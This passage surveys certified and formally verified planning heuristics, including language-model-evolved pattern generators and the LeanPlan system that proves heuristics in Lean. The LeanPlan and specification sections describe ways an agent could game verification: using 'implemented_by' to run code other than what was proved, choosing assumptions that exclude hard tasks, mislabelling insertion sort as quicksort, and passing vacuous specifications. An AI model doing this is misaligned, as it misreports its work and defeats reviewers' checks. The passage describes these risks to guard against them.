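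Results from other kinds of optimisation suggest that the newer format may take less computing time. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that writing proofs for VeriPB added 19 percent to the median solving time, although a tenth of the instances took more than 4.61 times as long. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports a median increase of 10.7 percent, but checking a proof took almost six times as long as solving the problem. The effort was worthwhile because the proofs exposed nine cases where Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, wrongly reported a solution as optimal.

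*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) notes that certificates of optimality or unsolvability, whatever their format, can be exponentially long in the size of the task, unless two complexity classes that researchers believe are different turn out to be equal.

### Checking the certificate format

A user of certificates has to trust the verifier and the theory behind it. In *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, Traytel (2026) reduced the risk of an error in the theory by proving two results in Isabelle, the theorem prover that Abdulaziz and colleagues used for Miconic. The first is that a valid certificate for B rules out every plan with cost below B, and the second is that a finished A* run with a pattern database or hᵐᵃˣ yields a valid certificate. Traytel also showed that each set of assumptions is consistent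 by applying it to a concrete task. The proof doesn't cover the length of certificates, so the claim of a constant-factor slowdown still depends on the original argument.

Language models wrote most of this proof. According to its entry in Isabelle's proof archive, *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the part up to the main theorem under Traytel's guidance, and Claude Fable 5 wrote the rest with little interaction. Isabelle checks every step regardless of who wrote it, so readers only have to judge whether the definitions and theorems are the right ones.

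### One certificate per task or one proof per domain

Every task needs its own certificate. If certifying makes a search take ten times as long, a thousand ten-minute searches would need an extra 1,500 hours of computing, not counting the time to verify the certificates. A proof that a heuristic is admissible throughout a domain takes more work at first but little afterwards. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira and colleagues use one proof per domain, and for each new task the planner only has to check quickly that the task meets the proof's assumptions.

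Certificates are the better choice for a few important tasks, or for a heuristic that changes often, since a new version doesn't require a new proof for the whole domain. They can also confirm that an answer is correct even if the heuristic overestimates on other tasks and so can't be proved admissible. They also expose errors in the search code, which a proof about the heuristic alone would miss. But a certificate is available only after the search, whereas a domain proof is available before it begins. If the planner runs out of memory while writing the certificate, the user may have a valid plan but no way to tell whether it is optimal.

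## What do restricted program classes guarantee, and what do they cost?

A proof that every program in a class has a certain property covers even programs that nobody has written yet, whereas a certificate covers one answer and a domain proof covers one heuristic. For example, every weighted sum of description-logic features terminates. Other classes of programs can offer similar guarantees if they restrict what the output is used for, the language the program is written in or its structure.

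### Programs that only choose what to ignore

In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) use a language model to evolve Python programs that read a task and return a collection of patterns, not a heuristic value. Each pattern lists the facts to keep, and the planner simplifies the task by ignoring the rest. Fixed planner code then calculates the exact remaining cost in each simplified task and stores the results in a table called a pattern database.

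Suppose the truck task has two packages, p and q. The truck and both packages start at A and must end at B, and every action costs 1. The full task has 18 states. A pattern that keeps the truck and p but ignores q leaves six states, and working backwards from the goal gives the cost of reaching it from each one.

| Truck | Package p | Cheapest simplified plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | none needed | 0 |
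| B | in truck | unload | 1 |
| A | B | drive | 1 |
| A | in truck | drive, unload | 2 |
| A | A | load, drive, unload | 3 |
| B | A | drive, load, drive, unload | 4 |

These costs never exceed the true costs. Any plan for the full task still works after the ignored facts are erased from every state it passes through. Each action is still possible, because erasing facts can only remove conditions, and the last state still satisfies what remains of the goal. The plan therefore solves the simplified task at the same cost, so an optimal plan for the simplified task costs no more than an optimal plan for the full task.

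This proof holds whichever facts the pattern keeps, so the heuristic is admissible however the program chooses them, even at random.

Combining several patterns takes more care. The true cost from the start is 5, because the truck has to load both packages, drive once and unload both. The pattern with the truck and p gives 3, as does the one with the truck and q. Their maximum, 3, is admissible but low, while their sum, 6, is too high because it counts the drive twice.

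Cost partitioning avoids this by dividing the cost of each action among the patterns. Phung and colleagues use saturated cost partitioning, which takes the patterns in order, gives each one only as much of every action's cost as its table needs, and passes on the rest. The table above needs the full cost of driving but nothing for loading or unloading q. Driving is therefore free in the second pattern, so its estimate is 2 and the sum is 5, which is exactly right. The sum can never be too high, because each pattern's estimate is at most its share of a plan's cost, and the shares add up to no more than the plan's cost.

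### How well the evolved patterns work

Each evolution started from a program that puts every goal fact into its own pattern, and ran for 100 rounds with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and 129 training tasks per domain. Programs scored higher when their searches expanded fewer states and finished sooner. The table uses 30 test tasks per domain to compare the evolved programs with standard methods that systematically list small patterns.

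| Domain | Single facts | Up to three facts | Systematic, with selection | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 12 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Childsnack | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Floortile | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Miconic | 3 | 20 | 19 | 4 |
| Rovers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite | 5 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Transport | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Total | 40 | 75 | 74 | 61 |

The evolved programs solved fewer tasks than the two strongest methods only because of Miconic. Without that domain, they solved 57 tasks and the other two methods solved 55 each. Phung and colleagues also replaced the non-goal facts in the evolved patterns with random ones. This lowered the total from 61 solved tasks to 41, so evolution had found useful combinations of facts.

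The evolved patterns are larger but far fewer. Across 40 tasks that all methods solved, the programs selected 1,230 patterns, while the method with up to three facts used 49,157. The evolved heuristic usually guided the search less well than that method, expanding fewer states on only 15 of 55 tasks, but it was faster to evaluate, and its searches took less time on 54 of 76 tasks.

Training scores predicted these results poorly. The score rose most in Miconic, by 0.484, but the evolved program solved only one more test task there than the single-fact patterns it started from. In Satellite, where the score rose least, by 0.009, the evolved program solved 11 more.

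### Free code with a safe output

Phung and colleagues call their generators interpretable, and the patterns often have a clear meaning. In Transport, for example, one type of pattern follows a package from its starting place through every vehicle to its destination. The researchers did not test whether people can predict which patterns a generator will select, and some of the published code is surprising.

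The Childsnack generator limits the size of most of its patterns with a function called `count_vars`, which counts the objects a pattern mentions instead of its facts. With three trays, ten sandwiches and three children at one table, a pattern can mention 17 objects, which is within the limit of 20, but contain 36 facts, because each sandwich could be on each tray. Those facts have about 69 billion combinations, while the experiments allowed at most five million states per pattern. The patterns had no more than 20 facts on the tasks that the planner solved, so this apparent mistake may have kept it from solving some larger tasks.

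The Blocksworld generator ranks its patterns with an elaborate formula, but it drops patterns only when the collection exceeds 500 million states. Exceeding that limit would take more than 470 patterns of the largest allowed size, so the ranking almost never affects which patterns it keeps. The Floortile generator reads rows and columns from the names of the tiles, so renaming the tiles could change the heuristic.

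None of this affects admissibility, but admissibility is the only guarantee. A generator can still choose useless patterns, crash or run forever. But it runs only once per task, so slow code does less harm than in a heuristic that the search calls in every state.

The restriction also limits what the program can contribute. An unrestricted program for Blocksworld can add two actions to its estimate for every cycle of blocks that stand in each other's way. A pattern generator that detects such a cycle can't add those actions directly, so it has to find a pattern that accounts for them and is still small enough to compute.

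### Formulas from a grammar

Before FunSearch, evolved heuristics came from a fixed grammar, a list of building blocks and ways to combine them. A small grammar for the lift domain, with w waiting and r riding passengers, shows what this approach offered:

E → w | r | any whole number | E + E | E − E | min(E, E) | max(E, E)

Each E can be replaced by any option on the right, so the grammar produces 2w + r as w + w + r. The building blocks guarantee that every formula terminates, leaves the state unchanged and always gives the same state the same value, regardless of the passengers' names or the order they are listed in.

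The grammar also makes consistency easy to check for all lift tasks at once. Only boarding and leaving change the counts, so a formula is consistent if these two conditions hold for all whole numbers for which the action is possible:

- boarding: E(w, r) − E(w − 1, r + 1) ≤ 1
- leaving: E(w, r) − E(w, r − 1) ≤ 1

As expected, 2w + r passes and 3w + r fails the first condition. Checking longer formulas requires a solver. These conditions involve only whole numbers, addition and comparison, and Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a procedure can decide every such statement.

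A grammar that can multiply two counts loses this advantage. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial with whole-number coefficients, whether it equals zero for some whole-number inputs. So in a domain with enough different counts, even whether a formula ever reaches zero can be undecidable. But some heuristics need products, including the VisitAll heuristic that works on every map.

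A narrower grammar can guarantee consistency and admissibility without a separate check. If the building blocks are heuristics already known to have both properties, and the only operations are minimum, maximum and average, every formula has them too. But no formula's value can exceed the highest value among its building blocks, so the maximum of all the building blocks is the most informative formula in the class. A learner could improve on it only by finding a formula that is faster to compute.

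Even small extensions to the program class weaken the guarantee. An if-then-else that chooses between two admissible heuristics is still admissible, because its value in each state comes from one of them, but it may not be consistent. For example, a formula could return 2w + r when the lift is at floor 1 and 0 otherwise. With one waiting passenger and r = 0, moving the lift away from floor 1 lowers the value from 2 to 0, which is more than the action cost of 1 and so violates consistency. Adding two admissible heuristics can also produce an inadmissible one, as when 2w + r is added to itself.

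A grammar doesn't make formulas clear, either. Genetic programming produced the scheduling formula that subtracted the queue length from itself, even though the building blocks were simple.

### Programs with few lines and pointers

A policy chooses actions directly, so it needs no search when it runs. Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson (2023), in *Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search*, look for policies in the form of short planning programs. Each line of a program is an action, a conditional jump or an end instruction. The programs also use pointers, which are variables that hold the number of an object. A program can increase or decrease a pointer by one, copy it or compare it with another. Jumps depend only on two flags, which record whether the result of the last such operation was positive, zero or negative.

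This program reverses a list, with pointer i starting at position 0:

```text
0  set j to the last position
1  swap the items at i and j
2  decrease j by one
3  increase i by one
4  compare j with i
5  unless j is less than i, go to line 1
6  end
```

With four items, the program swaps positions 0 and 3, then 1 and 2, and stops when j is 1 and i is 2. The same seven lines work for much longer lists, because the pointers do not depend on the length.

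Actions that are impossible in a state have no effect, so a program can fail only by ending before it reaches the goal or by looping forever. On a single task, a computer can always detect either failure. The program has no memory apart from the state, the pointers, the flags and the current line, and these have finitely many combinations. The program must therefore eventually end or repeat a combination, and if it repeats one, it will loop forever.

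This check can take a lot of time and memory because it has to store every combination. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues tested a program that counts how often a value occurs in a list. On 102 lists, the run took 1.8 seconds without the check and 1,543 seconds with it. The check ran out of memory on their list-reversal program.

No such check covers a whole domain. A program can use a few pointers as counters and simulate any computation for as long as the size of the task allows. The halting-problem construction therefore works here too, unless the number of program lines is limited.

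Unlike sampling from a language model, the search for programs is guaranteed to find one that solves all the training tasks if one exists within the chosen limits, given enough time and memory. If the search finishes without a result, no such program exists. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of lines. With two pointers and twelve possible actions per line, the upper bound is about 34 billion programs for seven lines and 3 billion billion for eleven.

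With its most reliable guide, the search found programs for all nine domains in the study, using ten small training tasks in each. The search took 45 minutes for Sorting and ten seconds for Gripper. The programs also solved all the larger test tasks. For example, the Gripper program was learned from tasks with at most 11 balls but solved tasks with as many as 1,011. The proof of correctness covers only the ten training tasks in each domain, so the evidence that the programs work on larger tasks comes only from testing.

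These programs can be inefficient. The one for Gripper carries one ball at a time, although the robot has two grippers. With ten balls, it takes 40 actions, while the shortest plan takes 29. The list-reversal program from 2023 has two pointers, and its running time grows with the square of the list's length. It needed almost an hour for 102 lists of up to 11,100 items. In the first version of *Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search*, Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson (2021) allowed a third pointer, fixed at the end of the list, and found the faster program shown above. It reversed 50 lists of up to 50,000 items in under three seconds.

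Tight limits can also make programs harder to understand. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues call their eleven-line sorting program "succinct but complex to interpret". One of its two pointers never leaves the first position, so every item must pass through that position on its way to another. The familiar selection-sort algorithm is easier to follow, but it needs two more lines and another pointer to mark the smallest item.

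### Trees and rules that imitate neural networks

A decision tree restricts a policy to nodes that each test one feature and leaves that each name an action. The tree always terminates after a limited number of tests, and a few simple conditions describe the set of states that reach each leaf. A solver can therefore check the leaves one at a time if it also has a model of what the actions do.

Good decision trees are hard to learn directly, so researchers often train a neural network first, then train a tree to imitate it. VIPER, a method Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, gives more weight to states where the wrong action would do more harm. In their three case studies, the trees performed as well as the original networks, and the researchers proved a property of each tree, such as that one never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong.

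In 2018, Verma and colleagues introduced programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, which searches for a program in a small language that behaves much like a neural policy. In a car-racing simulator, the programs drove more smoothly than the networks and transferred better to new tracks, but were slower on the training tracks.

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, a 2025 position paper, questions how much of this advantage comes from the programs. It re-examines four earlier comparisons and finds that neural policies generalised as well as the programs after simple changes to their training, such as giving them the same few inputs or rewarding more cautious driving. It argues that fairer tests would use problems that need algorithmic structure, such as a stack.

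The evidence on clarity is also mixed. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compared several kinds of small policy using measures related to simulatability, without human participants. More interpretable policies did not always perform worse, but no single kind offered the best balance between interpretability and performance on every task.

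Rules can be just as simple in planning if someone supplies the right features. For example, the case split in Abdulaziz and colleagues' lift proof amounts to a list of four rules, starting with "let a waiting passenger board", and the lift follows the first rule that applies. An ordinary decision tree cannot search for a waiting passenger by itself, because it has a fixed list of inputs and no loops.

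### Comparing the classes

| Class | What it can express | What holds for every program | What a person can read | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern generators | any choice of facts to keep | the heuristic is admissible | the patterns, more easily than the code | 61 tasks solved instead of 75, almost entirely because of Miconic |
| Lift grammar without products | sums, minimums and maximums of counts | it terminates, and a procedure can decide consistency | short formulas | no products or loops |
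| Planning programs | loops over objects with a few pointers | a computer can detect endless loops on each task | about ten lines, not always clear | 40 actions instead of 29 for ten balls in Gripper |
| Decision trees | tests of fixed features | it stops after a limited number of tests | small trees | no loss in VIPER's three cases, but no loops |

The losses are not directly comparable because they come from different problems and baselines. The guarantees also differ. Pattern generators are the only class in the table whose members all have a property that A* needs, and they do this with unrestricted Python. For the other classes, the restriction mainly ensures that programs stop or makes them easier to check. None of the four classes guarantees that a heuristic is descending or that a policy reaches the goal in every task, so these properties still need a proof for each program.

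## Can a proof checker certify unrestricted code?

Pattern generators make a proof about each program unnecessary. The alternative is to let a program compute the heuristic value in any way and require a proof with it. The Isabelle proof for one Miconic heuristic took thousands of lines, so for a long time this was hardly practical. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira and colleagues used a language model to write both the program and the proof, and a proof checker to verify the proof.

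### A program and its proof in one language

Lean 4 is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Every expression in it has a type; for example, a function from natural numbers to natural numbers has the type Nat → Nat. Statements are also types, and a proof of a statement is an expression of that type. Checking a proof is therefore the same kind of task as checking that a function declared to return a number does return one.

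The heuristic 2w + r and a small theorem about it look like this, adapted from an example in *LeanPlan*:

```lean
def h (w r : Nat) : Nat := 2 * w + r

theorem boarding (w r : Nat) : h (w + 1) r = 1 + h w (r + 1) := by
  unfold h
  omega
```

The first line is an ordinary program that Lean can compile and run. The theorem refers to that program by name and states that boarding lowers the value by exactly one for all natural numbers w and r. The last two lines are tactics, which are commands that build the proof. The first tactic replaces h with its definition, and the second proves the remaining arithmetic.

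Tactics can be long, clever or faulty, but they only produce a candidate proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks every step, regardless of where the proof came from. If a tactic or a language model makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the result. As with Isabelle, readers therefore have to judge only the definitions and the theorem statement.

Lean doesn't get around the undecidability of admissibility. It checks proofs, and somebody still has to find them.

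### From a domain file to an accepted heuristic

LeanPlan first runs a fixed translation program, which uses no language model, to turn the PDDL domain into a Lean module describing its actions. The heuristic and the proof must use this module, so the agent cannot substitute a proof about an easier domain.

The agent is GPT-5.6 Sol, working in a sandbox without access to the test tasks. It receives the module, the training tasks, a library of shared proofs and the results of Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, on the same training tasks. It writes a heuristic, runs the planner, reads the errors and revises. One of its tools checks reachable states for any action that lowers the heuristic's value by more than the action's cost. If the tool finds one, no proof can exist, so the agent doesn't waste effort looking for one. The agent tried about ten heuristics per domain and decided when to stop.

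The agent also chooses the domain assumptions, which are properties that the proof depends on but PDDL does not enforce. For Miconic, these include that the goal is to serve certain passengers, that each of them has exactly one destination, and that the lift and each passenger start in at most one place. The planner can test each assumption on a task file. The agent then has to prove that the actions preserve the properties the proof depends on, such as a passenger never being in two places. The Isabelle framework had assumed ten such invariants without proving them.

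These tests have already revealed an error in one Floortile training task from the 2023 competition. A tile occupied by a robot was also marked as clear, so a second robot could drive onto it. The organisers have since corrected the file.

The proof must show that the heuristic is goal-aware and consistent for every task that passes the tests and every state the search can reach. The shared library contains a general proof that these two properties imply admissibility, and a proof that any plan A* returns is valid and has the lowest possible cost. The theorems refer to the same function that the search calls, so the heuristic that runs cannot differ from the one that was proved.

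An automatic controller then examines the files instead of relying on the agent's own report of success. It rejects any file that contains `sorry` or `admit`, which leave a gap in a proof, `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code instead of the kernel, or new axioms. The controller rebuilds everything, confirms that the theorems depend only on Lean's standard axioms, and tests the assumptions on all training tasks. Finally, A* with the new heuristic must solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion and expand fewer states in total on the tasks that both solve.

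For a new task, the planner reads the files, fills the action templates with the task's objects, tests the assumptions and starts A*. It needs neither the language model nor a new proof. If a test fails, the planner does not use the heuristic.

### Why the lift heuristic never overestimates

The agent's Miconic heuristic, which appeared in the first section, adds the number of floors still needed to 2w + r:

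h(s) = 2 · |W| + |R| + |F|

W is the set of passengers who are waiting, and R is the set of those aboard. Both include only passengers whom the goal mentions and who have not arrived. F is the set of floors still needed, which are the origins of passengers in W and the destinations of passengers in W and R, excluding the lift's current floor.

Every action costs 1, so consistency means that no action may lower the value by more than 1. There are three kinds of action.

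1. Moving the lift leaves W and R alone. The lift arrives at one floor, so at most one floor drops out of F. The floor it leaves may come back into F if somebody still needs it. The value falls by at most 1.
2. When a passenger boards, W loses one member and R gains one, which changes the value by −2 + 1 = −1. The passenger's origin is the lift's floor, which F leaves out anyway, and the destination is still needed. F therefore stays the same.
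3. When a passenger leaves, R loses one member. The destination is again the lift's floor, so F stays the same and the value falls by 1.

When a passenger the goal doesn't mention boards or leaves, none of the three sets changes. In a goal state, all three sets are empty and the heuristic's value is 0. By the chain of inequalities from the first section, the heuristic is admissible in every lift task that meets the assumptions.

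Suppose the lift is at floor 1, Anna is waiting at floor 2, Ben is waiting at floor 3, and both want to go to floor 4.

| Action | Waiting | Aboard | Floors still needed | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start at floor 1) | 2 | 0 | 2, 3, 4 | 7 |
| Move to floor 2 | 2 | 0 | 3, 4 | 6 |
| Anna boards | 1 | 1 | 3, 4 | 5 |
| Move to floor 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben boards | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Move to floor 4 | 0 | 2 | none | 2 |
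| Anna leaves | 0 | 1 | none | 1 |
| Ben leaves | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Here the estimate is exact at every step, but it is too low if the lift has to visit a floor twice. For example, if Anna wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3 and Ben from floor 3 to floor 2, the heuristic starts at 4 + 2 = 6, but the shortest plan has seven actions. After Anna boards, moving from floor 2 to floor 3 removes floor 3 from F and adds floor 2 back, so the value stays at 4.

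The five-tier heuristic from the Isabelle proof is designed to guide hill climbing, so in every state some action must lower it, and a large drop is desirable, whereas A* needs a heuristic that no action lowers too much. Suppose two passengers are waiting at floor 2 to go to floor 3, and the lift is at floor 1. The tiers give 5 + 5 = 10, or 8 after subtracting the 2 that remains at the goal, although six actions are enough. When the lift arrives at floor 2, each passenger's value drops by one, so a single action lowers the sum by two. The set F counts floor 2 only once, and the *LeanPlan* heuristic returns 4 + 2 = 6.

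This difference also affects the proofs. The proof for the five tiers required a person to name a suitable action in each of several situations. The consistency proof required no such choice because it bounds each kind of action in turn.

Although the agent could have written any program, its Miconic heuristic is a weighted sum of three features. Description logic can define the set behind each feature, including the set of floors still needed. Miconic therefore illustrates the method well, but it is a weak test of whether the method works for code that can't be written as weighted features.

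### What the code adds in Spanner

The Spanner heuristic does go beyond them. Let L be the number of loose nuts, C the number of usable spanners that the worker carries, and D the distance to the gate. If all nuts are tight, the value is 0. Otherwise it is

h(s) = L + max(0, L − C) + D,

unless the spanners carried and those still ahead number fewer than L. In that case the program returns 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, and A* discards the state.

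The proof again goes action by action. Walking lowers D by at most 1. Picking up a spanner lowers the maximum by at most 1. Tightening a nut lowers L by 1 but uses up a spanner, so L − C doesn't change. The dead-end test adds another case to check, because an action that led from a value of 2⁴⁰ back to an ordinary value would violate consistency. No action can do this, because a shortage of spanners is permanent.

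With ten spanners at location 1 and two loose nuts at the gate, three steps from the worker, the hand-designed feature heuristic returns 10 + 2 + 3 = 15 because it counts every spanner on the ground. The code uses max(0, L − C) instead and returns 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, which is the true cost. A weighted sum could match this term only if someone supplied that maximum as a feature, and it would still lack the dead-end signal.

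### Proving less by checking more

Some of the heuristics contain algorithms that would be laborious to verify. The Sokoban heuristic looks up distances in tables that it fills by breadth-first search. The program checks the finished tables for the few properties that the proof uses, such as distances that fall by at most one per move, so the agent didn't have to prove that the search is correct. If a table fails, the program replaces it with zeros, which makes the heuristic weaker but keeps it admissible.

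In Cisterns, a new domain about moving water through hoses one unit at a time, the program uses greedy selection and a maximum-flow algorithm to find a weight for each tank that has a goal level. Suppose tank A has two units too many, tank B has two too few, and the only route between them leads through a third tank. With weights 1 for A and −1 for B, the weighted sum of the surpluses is 1 · 2 + (−1) · (−2) = 4, and at least four transfers are necessary. The planner accepts such weights only after checking that no action changes the sum by more than the action's cost.

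This is the same test used for potential heuristics, with one condition per action, except that a program replaces the linear program. The proof covers only the check, so nobody has to trust or understand the flow algorithm. This is also a practical way to avoid having to verify unrestricted code, because the complicated part may do anything as long as a simple part can check that the result is good.

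### Results

Pereira and colleagues obtained a heuristic and an accepted proof in all thirteen domains. Ten of the domains came from the 2023 competition, and the team designed the other three so that the language model could not have seen them. On average, each domain cost about $17 and took about 70 minutes, not counting the time to run Scorpion for comparison. The table shows how many of 90 test tasks each planner solved within 300 seconds each.

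| Domain | Scorpion | LeanPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 11 | 20 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 16 |
| Ferry | 19 | 29 |
| Floortile | 20 | 20 |
| Miconic | 40 | 37 |
| Rovers | 17 | 18 |
| Satellite | 27 | 25 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 72 |
| Transport | 17 | 14 |
| Competition total | 221 | 281 |
| Orrery (new) | 18 | 20 |
| Cisterns (new) | 26 | 25 |
| Qubit Routing (new) | 7 | 22 |
| New-domain total | 51 | 67 |

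Spanner accounts for 42 of the 60 extra competition tasks that LeanPlan solves, and the researchers attribute that gain to the dead-end test. Without Spanner, LeanPlan still leads by 209 to 191. Scorpion does better in five domains. In Sokoban, its simplified tasks probably capture some of the ways boxes obstruct each other, whereas the generated heuristic treats each box separately.

Without a useful heuristic, the proved planner, LeanPlan, takes about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion to search the competition tasks that both solve, so its lead must come from its heuristics. They also help on tasks larger than those they were trained on. Of 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion 13.

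Scorpion, by contrast, needs no preparation for a new domain. The comparison also used one language model and one agent run per domain, so it isn't clear how much the quality of the heuristics would vary between runs.

The assumptions excluded three of the 1,170 test tasks, all in Cisterns. Scorpion solved one of the three, which explains its lead there. The controller tests the assumptions only on training tasks, so an agent could assume that tasks are small. The prompt forbids using assumptions to avoid hard tasks, and because they excluded so few tasks, there is little sign that the agent did this.

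### What the proof does not cover

The theorems don't cover the program that reads the PDDL files. If that program misread the goal, A* would find an optimal plan for the wrong task. The guarantee also depends on the Lean definitions of what PDDL actions do, on Lean's kernel, and on the compiler and runtime that turn the proved function into a running program. To test these parts, the researchers checked every plan with VAL, which accepted them all. Whenever several planners solved a task, their plans also had the same cost.

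Lean has an attribute, `implemented_by`, that makes the compiler run a different function from the one the theorems describe. An agent could use it to prove a property of one heuristic and run another, and a list of axioms would not reveal this. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for verified software, screens submissions for tricks of this kind. LeanPlan's controller, as published, does not check for `implemented_by`. Nothing suggests that the agent used it, and a search of the source files would normally find it, but the claim that the proof covers the running code depends on its absence.

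LeanPlan also does not certify dead ends. A value of 2⁴⁰ means only that no plan costs less than 2⁴⁰, so a more expensive one might exist. When the search runs out of states, the planner therefore reports that it found no plan, not that the task is unsolvable.

The proof also doesn't show that the heuristic is useful. A function that returns zero everywhere is goal-aware and consistent, but it gives a search no guidance. Verified programming in general has the same weakness. *P³* (2026) reports that agents sometimes satisfy a formal specification with an exponential-time program that is too slow to use in practice. LeanPlan measures usefulness through the comparison with Scorpion on the training tasks. Lean guarantees that the heuristic terminates, because it can only be used to reason about functions that do, but it doesn't guarantee that the heuristic is fast.

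### Does the proof also explain the heuristic?

For Miconic and Spanner, the proof largely explains how the heuristic works. Each term counts actions that every plan must contain, and the proof shows that no action is counted twice. A reader who has followed the proof knows why the estimate is never too high and can predict where it will be too low, for instance when the lift has to return to a floor. By the definition of interpretability given at the start of this comparison, these heuristics do well, and better than any of the packing programs.

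However, the explanation comes from the action counts, and a proof can succeed without them. In Cisterns, the program computes 28 sets and 17 candidate lists of weights per task, and the proof doesn't explain why those particular numbers make good estimates. The Satellite heuristic adds five bounds, each with its own exceptions, to its count of open goals. Lean's kernel accepts all of this just as it accepts 2w + r. In the published prompt, the researchers ask for performance and a proof but don't mention clarity, and they did not test whether people understand the results.

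Verified code can also contain misleading parts. The Sokoban file includes a function with an explicit dead-end test, but the planner never calls that function. Someone who read only the file could easily believe that the heuristic detects dead ends this way, much as a reader of c12 might think its five useless branches matter.

A proof that code meets its specification doesn't show which algorithm the code uses. *On Abstraction & Rubrics*, a chapter of the tutorial for the proof language F*, illustrates this with sorting. Insertion sort and quicksort can both satisfy a specification that requires the output to be in order, the items to be the same as in the input, and the sort to make at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. The tutorial reports that agents sometimes write an insertion sort and call it quicksort, and the only remedy it offers is to read the code. Similarly, a proof of admissibility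 doesn't distinguish the lift heuristic from the zero function, because both are admissible.

A proof also doesn't explain why a heuristic does badly. Consistency doesn't explain Scorpion's lead in Miconic or Transport. People need experiments to find the reasons, as they did with c14.

### A verified planner for established heuristics

Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026), in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, instead built a planner in Lean around established heuristics that work in any domain, and proved that A* returns a lowest-cost plan whenever the heuristic is admissible. They believe this is the first fully formal proof of A*'s correctness. The original 1968 proof assumes without proof that every optimal path contains a state the search hasn't finished with. Lean requires a proof of this step, so they added one.

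People wrote most of the roughly 10,400 lines. Aristotle, a language-model system from Harmonic, wrote about 2,000, including the central step of the A* proof. It also proved several heuristics admissible without help, but failed in seven runs on hᵐᵃˣ. The researchers then split the argument into two precisely stated parts, and Aristotle completed the proof in eight more runs. In *LeanPlan*, GPT-5.6 Sol had no such help, but it had a shared library and could choose heuristics that suited its proofs.

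The planner is still a demonstration. It lists every combination of facts before it searches, so it can handle only about 10 to 20 yes-or-no facts. A lift task with 12 facts took 11 seconds with hᵐᵃˣ, and one with 18 crashed. An unverified program also prepares the planner's input, whereas LeanPlan proves parts of that step correct. When neither had a useful heuristic, LeanPlan solved 162 tasks and Scorpion solved 166, which shows that a search proved correct need not be slow.

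### How far verified code has come

Planning heuristics are convenient to verify because the property to prove is short and always the same. Results for other kinds of program suggest that finding proofs is becoming routine for small functions. VeriContest is a collection of about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust, with specifications. The VeriContest paper reports that the best model found a proof at the first attempt for 13.95 percent of them, using a verifier called Verus. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 Lean theorems translated from 1,007 of the problems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20.

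The two figures aren't directly comparable. The company that built the translation tool obtained the second with a newer model and up to 40 official checks per theorem, although the first check accepted 71 percent of the proofs.

Proofs about larger or more realistic code remain harder. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) report a system that proved or refuted all 189 tasks in an older benchmark. They then built a harder test from Rust programs that a tool had translated into Lean, with overflow, failed array accesses and loops that change data in place. Given 30 minutes per statement, the system proved 52.7 percent of a sample of 2,000 and left the rest unresolved. In *Vero*, where agents write and verify whole projects of several modules, the best agent completed 27 of 43 projects.

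### When the specification is wrong

As proofs become easier to produce, it matters more whether the specification is right. On VeriContest, the model that had trouble with proofs also wrote acceptable specifications for only 48.31 percent of the problems. The later run was given the specifications and did not have to write them.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specification that is too weak. A function should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated specification requires the result to have the minimum length but not to come from the collection. For the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would allow [9]. The verifier still accepts the program, because the program satisfies the specification as written. Among several thousand verified programs from different systems, only 42.3 percent passed three further checks of their specifications without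 a warning. A warning can also result from a failed proof attempt rather than a defect in the specification, so the true share of good specifications may be higher. Reviewers also marked 36 of 61 suspicious-looking reference specifications as probably defective.

A program can pass a proof checker because its specification requires almost nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs for one set of problems, but 94.7 percent of those stated no condition that their result had to meet. In the researchers' own system, which requires each program to refer to a separate specification, 11 to 15 percent of fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one likely cause. If the specification for finding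 a maximum requires only that the result not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] passes. Errors in translation or in the tests could also explain some of the failures.

*LeanPlan* largely avoids this danger because the agent doesn't write the main statement. Goal awareness and consistency are the same two conditions in every domain, so people have to review them only once. The F* tutorial recommends the same practice after agents wrote slightly different specifications for four sorting programs, each of which needed its own review. For each domain in *LeanPlan*, a reviewer still has to read the agent's list of assumptions. If an assumption is too narrow, the planner refuses tasks that it should accept, but this does not produce a wrong answer. An error in the shared definitions, such as those of "reachable" or "goal", would be worse because it would affect all thirteen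 proofs and the kernel would not detect it.
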